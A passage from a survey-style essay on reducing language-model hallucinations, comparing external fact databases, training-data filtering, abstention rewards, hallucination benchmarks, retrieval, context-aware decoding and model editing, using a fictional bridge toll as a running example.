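*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge in a sentence about Napoleon's birth. The common knowledge that people are born on a particular date helps a model with every biography. The date itself helps only with Napoleon, so it can go into a database. The team later renamed their design the limited-memory language model.

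They began by having GPT-4o mark the facts in a small sample of passages. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on this sample, and it marked the rest of the corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In front of each fact, it inserted a database lookup. In simplified notation, the sentence about Napoleon became:

> Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

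Each part of this sentence plays a different role in training.

1. The model learns to predict "Napoleon was born on" in the usual way.
2. It also learns to predict the start of the lookup and the query "Napoleon, birth date", which teaches it when to consult the database and what to ask for.
3. It reads the date inside the brackets, but training does not reward it for predicting that date.
4. It learns to predict the date after the brackets, which it can do by copying.

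The training loss is therefore

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier text),

where the sum covers every token *x*ₜ except the values that the database returns and the marker that closes each lookup.

The final date works like the repeated descriptions in Kim and colleagues' synthetic biographies, which taught models to copy facts but also to memorise them. Excluding the date's first mention, in the brackets, from the loss removes most of the training pressure to memorise it.

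When the trained model writes a query, a program finds the most similar entry in the database and pastes its value into the text. If no entry is similar enough, the program pastes "unknown".

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million weights and gave them a database of 54.6 million facts from the same Wikipedia text. They then checked each claim in biographies the models wrote. The largest model had 31.9 per cent of its claims supported, compared with 14.0 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0 per cent for Llama 2, which has 18 times as many weights. Llama 2 had to answer from memory, so the result shows that a small model can learn to look things up, but not that it knows as much as a large one.

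### Deleting a fact

To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They adapted an existing Llama model with 1 billion weights to look up facts in a database, fine-tuned it on the invented authors, and then deleted the database entries for 5 per cent of the material, without further training. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen the deleted material, and performance on everything else held up. By contrast, a leading method that removes facts by retraining the weights also damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors.

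The test is limited because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and because the original Llama model had learned nothing about these authors in pretraining. Deleting a fact also doesn't teach a model to abstain. The researchers had not trained their models to handle the reply "unknown", so a model might still guess.

Correcting an entry should be as easy as deleting one, although the team did not test this. An editor could change the Tellin Bridge's toll to zero on the morning the council abolished it, without training anything. The database would also include the travel site's wrong opening date, 1913, but an editor could find and fix that entry.

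### How much stays in the weights?

Storing each fact as a subject, a relation and a value leaves out much of what ordinary text contains. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead used a database of short pieces of text. The model searches it with the list of numbers that represents its current internal state, so it doesn't have to write out a query. They trained models with up to 360 million weights, the largest on 90 billion tokens of educational web text.

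Both teams also tested their models with the database switched off. The table compares their largest models with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. T-REx is a set of short statements that the model has to complete.

| Test | Ordinary model | With database | Database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
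| Feldman and colleagues, biographies | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% |
| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| Feldman and colleagues, TriviaQA | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| Feldman and colleagues, SimpleQA | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |

Without the database, the models did much worse than ordinary ones on T-REx and TriviaQA, which suggests that they stored fewer facts. The biography scores don't show this clearly, and the newer model scored higher than the ordinary one. These scores are the share of claims that are correct, so a model can raise its score by making vaguer claims.

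A low score with the database off could also mean that the model has stored a fact but can't recall it, because it was never trained to answer without a lookup. Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence from training on the invented authors. An ordinary model soon learned to predict the answers, while the model with the modified loss continued to predict them poorly.

The score of 21.7 per cent on SimpleQA was about the same as GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This comparison makes the small model look better than it is, because the version of SimpleQA that Feldman and colleagues used is meant to measure what models know without looking anything up.

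Feldman and colleagues checked a sample of their marked text and found that the software had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6 per cent. If such misses are random, a fact that appears in 1,000 documents will go unmarked about 26 times, and the model will train on it as usual. Famous facts are therefore the hardest to keep out of the weights, because they appear in the most documents. They are also the facts that models most often repeat when the prompt contradicts them.

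Neither team tested whether such a model would follow a document that contradicts what it has learned. Feldman and colleagues examined 45 wrong answers to questions about obscure subjects and found only one in which the model had retrieved the right fact but failed to use it. In 32 cases the lookup returned the wrong text, sometimes because the question was ambiguous (at least five books are called *Rage*). In the other 12, the model did not look up what it needed.

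Because the model usually relies on what it retrieves, it could favor the database over the prompt, much as a model can favor the facts it has stored. Suppose a user pastes in the council's notice of the new toll while the database still gives the toll as two crowns. A model trained to copy whatever the database returns may well answer "two crowns". Someone could at least correct the outdated fact in the database.

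*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to keep facts out of the weights, one that needs no database. Before pretraining, software replaces the names of people, places and events in the training data with placeholders. When the model is used, the software does the same to each question and any accompanying text, then restores the real names in the answer. A model trained this way could learn that some bridge charges two crowns, but not that it is the Tellin Bridge. It could still learn facts that involve no names, such as the usual notice period for a tenancy, so some parametric knowledge bias could remain.

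### Removing a whole topic

Developers can also filter training data by topic rather than quality, deleting every page about a subject, good or bad. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on a specialised area of biology.

The simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords. This cut about 8 per cent of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9 per cent from a shorter final stage. In a second version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those that were not about the filtered topic, which reduced the cut in that stage to about 5 per cent.

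To measure what the models knew, the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer without showing them the list of options. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance. They did somewhat better when they could see the options, but such scores can overstate knowledge. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. On general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

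The filtered models could still use information on the topic when the prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of research papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. However, the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a harder text might require more background.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, the models could read the medical words but were not trained to predict them, much as with the facts about Napoleon. In the other, Rathi and Radford also replaced the words with a blank marker, so the models could not read them either.

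The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering made them slightly worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine, but no worse at other sciences or the humanities. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, replacing the medical words made the model as poor at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents only made it as poor as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

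These models still answered medical questions despite lacking medical knowledge. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, but others were fluent and false, such as a warning that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. Filtering out a topic can thus lead a model to guess where it would otherwise have repeated a falsehood from its training data.

Filtering may also make abstention easier to teach. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with blank markers refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused other questions hardly more often. They suggest that the model only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it had not. This is a crude way of detecting gaps in its knowledge, and it worked for medicine as a whole. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious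 disease, so it would probably be hard to train them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

### A small model that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, wants to remove most of a model's knowledge, not just one topic. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pretraining fills a model with knowledge and, separately, builds the circuits that solve problems. Karpathy thinks the knowledge is probably holding models back, because they rely on it too much. He would keep what he calls the "cognitive core", a model that reasons well, can detect when it lacks a fact, and looks it up.

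Karpathy guesses that a billion weights could be enough. He argues that today's models have to be so large because a typical page of their training text is garbage, and most of their capacity goes on memorising it. He proposes using capable models to reduce the training text to the parts that teach thinking, then training a small model on the result, probably by having it imitate a larger model. He would keep some facts, because a model that had to look up every basic fact could not think for itself.

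The software blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that reasoning can be separated from knowledge so easily. People learn a method of reasoning from concrete examples and only later apply it more widely. If models learn the same way, removing the examples from their training data could also keep them from learning the method. He adds that larger models seem to form more abstract concepts, such as "animal" where a small model has only "dog", so good reasoning may need many weights even if it needs few facts.

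Some recent experiments favour Karpathy's view. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, 150 times fewer than Olmo 3 used in pretraining. It did well on the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K. Its developers suggest pairing such a model with an external store of facts, but they have not built one. Mathematics is also a favourable test for such a model, because a problem usually states most of the facts needed to solve it.

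Science questions depend more on outside knowledge. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) found that a base model with the key facts for each question in its prompt could substantially outperform a version of itself with extra training in reasoning. The reasoning models also improved when given the facts. So a model doesn't need to store every fact it reasons with. But the facts came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and working out which facts matter is a large part of solving a hard problem. A cognitive core would have to work that out itself, and it can't search for an idea it has never come across.

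The closest test of Goedecke's objection is to train two models on the same text but move only one model's facts into a database, as Feldman and colleagues did with their 360-million-weight models. On five tests of everyday reasoning and easy science, the model with a database averaged 55.1 per cent and the ordinary one 55.0. When both were trained on Wikipedia alone, the model with a database scored slightly lower, at 40.6 per cent against 41.8.

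At this size, moving facts into a database reduces basic language understanding little or not at all. The larger Olmo 3 model has about 90 times as many weights and was trained on more than 60 times as much text. Feldman and colleagues left out tests on which models this small score close to chance, so their comparison doesn't cover the harder reasoning that Goedecke expects to get worse.

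## How do model-based methods compare with cleaning the data?

Instead of cleaning the corpus, developers can train a model to decline questions it can't answer, give it documents to read, or change how it weighs and stores particular facts. Some of these methods can address errors that no data filter could, such as quoting a toll that the council abolished after the model was trained.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

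The singleton bound explains why a base model guesses, and post-training could in principle teach it to stop. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails because most tests penalise a wrong answer no more than an abstention. On these tests, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

If two models know the same facts, but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the guesser will rank higher on any test that scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. A developer who keeps the best-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to keep the guesser. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its guidelines "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. The researchers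 argue that adding another hallucination test would do little while most of the tests developers compete on still reward guessing.

They propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

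which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 75 per cent sure then expects to gain 0.75 points and lose 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it breaks even. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but that would make guessing worthwhile at anything above 67 per cent.) With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9.

Some school and university entrance exams already penalise wrong answers, and the candidates know the rule. Kalai and colleagues want the tests given to models to state the penalty too. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to use one level of caution for every test, which will be too high for some and too low for others. When the instructions state a confidence target, a good model can answer more freely at 0.5 than at 0.9, and testers can check whether it does.

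*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar score as a training reward. It gave Llama and Qwen models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and minus one for a hallucination, which corresponds to a target of 0.5. Hallucinations fell by 28.9 per cent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state its confidence, *q*, with each answer. The reward was

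*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model earns most by reporting *q* = *p*, which gives it *p*² on average. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and being honest about its chances. This training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

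When OpenAI announced the paper by Kalai and colleagues, it illustrated the effect of abstention with two of its models' results on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent of questions right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent. It got slightly fewer right, at 22 per cent, but only 26 per cent wrong, about a third as many errors as o4-mini.

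Abstention withholds right answers along with wrong ones, as Yona and colleagues showed in their simulation, and it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. It also works only when the model is uncertain, and the model may not be uncertain about a widely copied falsehood or a toll that was correct until last week.

### What does a low hallucination rate mean?

The company Artificial Analysis runs one of the main public tests of which facts models can recall and when they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as business, health and law. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, which models must answer without searching, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

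The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. That is very different from the share of its answers that are wrong.

As of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4 per cent, at medium reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon's rate also rounds to 4 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79 per cent of questions right, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for Carbon at high reasoning and for other models. We can use these scores to work out roughly what each model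 did with every 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum reasoning) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Argon has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, but it also gave the fewest correct answers. It declined or only partly answered about half the questions, while Fable did so for fewer than one in ten. About 87 per cent of Fable's full answers were right, even though its hallucination rate is high. Someone who can check the answers may well prefer Fable, but Argon may be better for someone who will act on them unchecked.

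Very small models show even more clearly that a low hallucination rate need not reflect knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent, which is better than nearly every large model. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1 per cent. Models of this size can't store many obscure facts, so they must have achieved these rates largely by declining to answer. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero.

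The formula also unfairly penalizes improvements to training data. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20 per cent. Its developers then improve the data, and it learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined. It still makes the same 10 errors, but its rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent.

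This quirk affects the company's overall ranking of models. In its Intelligence Index, accuracy on this test has a weight of 10 per cent, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5 per cent. If Fable learned the answers to one more question in every hundred and made no new mistakes, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose about 0.14 for its higher hallucination rate. The net score doesn't have this problem because it adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, like the reward in *TruthRL*.

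Rates from different versions of the test aren't comparable either. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15 per cent for Argon in September, before the company removed questions that had become too easy. The article attributed Argon's low rate to its declining to answer more often, since it was 13 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra.

Models have nonetheless made progress on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best net scores were only slightly above zero, and Claude models led because of their low hallucination rates. A year later, on a test with fewer easy questions, a Claude model leads because it answers more questions correctly.

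### Giving the model something to read

Retrieval reduces the need for a model to memorize facts. If the council report on the Tellin Bridge was not in the training data, retrieval can add it to the prompt, and the model can use it to answer which foundry made the steel.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, showed early on where retrieval helps. They created PopQA, a set of questions about obscure and well-known subjects that was later used to test PretrainRL. Larger models did better mainly on the well-known subjects, while retrieval helped most with the obscure ones. For one version of GPT-3, retrieved text corrected 17 per cent of the answers but turned another 10 per cent from right to wrong, usually because the search had found the wrong passage. The researchers got the best results by retrieving text only for less popular subjects and letting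 the model answer the rest from memory.

That trade-off has almost disappeared for short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1 per cent on SimpleQA. About 3 per cent of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there was little room for improvement.

Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, academic research and programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model played the user and asked a follow-up question after each answer. The tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. In programming, the team checked for invented software packages and functions. In the other subjects, they split the answers into single claims and had a language model read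 the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs.

A claim counted as a hallucination if its cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, with a hallucination rate of about 60 per cent without web search and about 30 per cent with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search had a rate of 38.2 per cent. Both models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

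Halving the rate is a large improvement, especially since Fan and colleagues chose papers and guidelines published early enough for the models to have trained on them. Search evidently helped with facts that the models had learned weakly or not at all. But the remaining errors were often claims that the cited source didn't support, so finding the right document wasn't enough. Errors also became more common later in the conversation, as models built on their earlier mistakes. Reasoning reduced hallucination, but longer reasoning didn't always reduce it further.

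The rates are somewhat uncertain. The automatic judge's decisions matched those of human readers 97.0 per cent of the time on whether a source existed, but only 87.9 per cent of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two humans agreed with each other on support 92.5 per cent of the time. The comparison covered only about 120 claims from ten answers. The uncertainty matters less for the gap between 60 and 30 per cent, because the same judge produced both figures.

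A model can give more wrong answers after a failed search than with no search. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what happens when the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Google's Gemma model answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly when it had no text, and 66.1 per cent when it had insufficient text. The extra text seems to have made the model more likely to attempt an answer, even though the text lacked the information needed. Kalai and colleagues make the related point that tests which reward guessing also reward it when a search finds nothing useful.

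Search can also find a page that is wrong. If a model looks up the Tellin Bridge and correctly cites the travel site for the wrong opening date of 1913, its claim would probably pass the HalluHard test, which checks claims against their sources and treats errors in the data as a separate problem. Retrieval therefore moves part of the data cleaning from the training corpus to the search results.

### Making the document count for more

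Retrieval doesn't help when a model reads the document and still answers from memory. Context-aware decoding addresses this without any training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Trusting Your Evidence*. At each step, the method gives every possible next word a score proportional to

*p*(word | document, question)^(1 + α) / *p*(word | question)^α,

where α controls how strongly to favour the document. With α at zero, the model behaves as usual.

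Suppose that without the council's notice in the prompt, a model gives "two crowns" a probability of 90 per cent and "free" 2 per cent. With the notice, the probabilities are 60 and 35 per cent, so the model would still usually answer "two crowns". With α at 1, the score for "two crowns" is 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 and the score for "free" is 0.35²/0.02 = 6.1. If those are the only two candidates, "free" now has a probability of 94 per cent, because the method amplifies the large increase that the notice caused.

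Shi and colleagues reported a 14.3 per cent gain on measures of factual accuracy when LLaMA summarised articles, and large gains on questions whose passages contradicted the model's memory. The method roughly doubles the computing needed for each word, because the model makes every prediction twice, once with the document and once without. It also needs access to the model's probabilities, which the companies behind the leading chatbots don't always provide.

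The more serious problem is that the method amplifies whatever the document contains. Suppose a model gives the bridge's correct opening date, 1931, a probability of 85 per cent and the wrong one, 1913, a probability of 5 per cent. After reading the travel site, it gives 1931 a probability of 60 per cent and 1913 a probability of 35 per cent, so it still usually gets the date right. With α at 1, the probability of the wrong date rises to 85 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the toll, and it doesn't take into account which document is correct.

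Developers can also train a model to follow its documents by giving it passages that contradict what it has memorised. Longpre and colleagues did this by swapping names in passages, which almost eliminated answers from memory on the questions used for training. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) paired answers that followed an altered passage with answers that ignored it, then used direct preference optimisation to make the first kind more likely. Measures of how faithfully several open models followed the passage rose by 35 to 280 per cent.

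These methods share the weakness of context-aware decoding, because they train the model to repeat deliberately false passages. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) tried to limit this problem by also training the model to ignore irrelevant passages. That protects against a search that returns the wrong page, but not against a relevant page with a mistake in it.

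Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained a model in *DisentQA* to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, so that it doesn't have to choose between them. Asked about the toll, such a model could answer "free" from the notice and "two crowns" from memory. The user, who usually has more information than the model about where the document came from, can then decide which to believe. This seems the best option when no one has decided in advance which source should take priority, though a program that needs a single answer can't use it.

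### Editing a stored fact

A developer who knows that a model has one fact wrong can try to change it directly in the weights. The best-known method, ROME, changes what a feed-forward layer returns for a particular name. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

The method first finds the list of numbers, *k*, that represents "Tellin Bridge" inside one layer. It then searches for a new value, *v*, that would make the model complete "The toll on the Tellin Bridge is" with "zero". Finally, it changes the layer's weights, *W*, so that

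*Wk* = *v*,

while changing the layer's output for other names as little as possible. A formula gives the required change, so the weights need no further training on text. A later version, MEMIT, can make thousands of edits at once.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updated the facts that follow from it. For example, a model that has learned that the bridge is free should no longer include it in a list of toll bridges. They found that editing methods often failed to make such changes consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead gave the best results on their test.

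Edits also do damage as they accumulate. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported in 2024 that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT first forgot earlier edits and other facts gradually, then lost their abilities abruptly. O'Neill and colleagues found similar problems when they taught a model facts one at a time by ordinary training. Editing may suit a handful of important corrections, but it isn't a practical way to keep up with thousands of changing tolls. For a single changed fact, putting the council's notice in the prompt is easier and works better.

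### Comparisons on the same model

A fair comparison would measure how much each method reduces hallucination in the same model, on the same questions. The percentages above come from different models and tests, so we can't compare them directly. Some studies come closer to this.

Junyi Li, Jie Chen and colleagues (2024) covered every stage of a model's development in *The Dawn After the Dark*, using 8,770 questions about medicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. They tried several remedies, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, retrieval, changes to decoding and better prompts. But they studied the effect of pretraining data by comparing existing models that also differed in other ways, rather than by training the same model on a cleaned and an uncleaned corpus.

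Two experiments from earlier sections each allow a rough comparison within a single model. Lee and colleagues changed only how their largest model chose each word and got about two-thirds of the error reduction they achieved by also changing the training text and objective, but the output became repetitive. Gekhman and colleagues could largely prevent the harm from fine-tuning on unknown facts either by changing the data or by stopping training early, so the two approaches were close substitutes in that case.

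Retrieval and further training are also competing ways to give a model new facts. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared them on the same models in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* and found that retrieval was consistently better, both for new facts and for ones the model had probably seen before. Training on several paraphrases of each fact narrowed the gap. Training on the more varied text in *Synthetic Mixed Training* later beat retrieval on a reading test, so which method works better depends partly on how much effort goes into the data.

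None of these studies filtered a pretraining corpus for accuracy and then tested whether the benefit survived once the model could abstain or search. It might not, because a model that looks up the opening date of the Tellin Bridge depends less on having the right date in its training data. But the benefit could also grow, since a model trained on fewer false claims might detect errors in retrieved pages more readily. An experiment could settle this by training two small models, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus, and testing both with and without abstention training and search.

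### Where the two approaches overlap

Most of the model-based methods also need carefully prepared data. To reward abstention, a developer needs thousands of questions with reliable answers, because a wrong answer key would penalize correct responses. Wee and Baghdadi found that the examples also have to match the knowledge stored in the particular model. Training on conflicting passages requires text that is false in a controlled way, which a filter for false statements would remove. Lamba and colleagues allow for this kind of overlap in their survey by placing a study in several categories when it affects more than one stage.

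Retrieval depends on data quality even more directly, because the model reads the documents when it answers. Cleaning may be more worthwhile here than in pretraining. A hospital's collection of guidelines, for example, is small enough for people to check, and a correction takes effect with the next question. The hospital can also delete last year's version, whereas a model trained on it may retain it permanently.

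The table shows how each method handles the five sources of a wrong answer. "Yes" means a method can lead the model to the right answer when it works well, and "avoids" means it can prevent a false statement without supplying the true one. The last column assumes the document in the prompt is correct.

| Method | Learned falsehood | Absent fact | Weakly learned fact | Outdated fact | Memory overrides the context |
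|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the corpus | Partly, if it removes a larger share of false pages than true ones | No | Partly, by freeing capacity | No | No |
| Correcting the corpus | Yes, for known errors | No | No | Only after retraining | Partly, in small experiments |
| Deduplication | Partly, if the falsehood was widely copied | No | No, and it can hurt | Partly, if the newest copy survives | Unclear |
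| Repeating or rewriting true facts | Partly, by outweighing the falsehood | No | Yes | No | No, and it may hurt |
| Training on new text | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, until the next change | No |
| Moving facts to a database | Yes, once someone corrects the entry | Yes, once someone adds it | Yes | Yes, once someone updates it | Untested |
| Rewarding abstention | Rarely, because the model is confident | Avoids | Avoids | Rarely, because the model is confident | No |
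| Retrieval or search | Yes, if the page found is right | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Context-aware decoding | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training on conflicting passages | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model editing | Yes, one fact at a time | Partly | Partly | Yes, one fact at a time | No |
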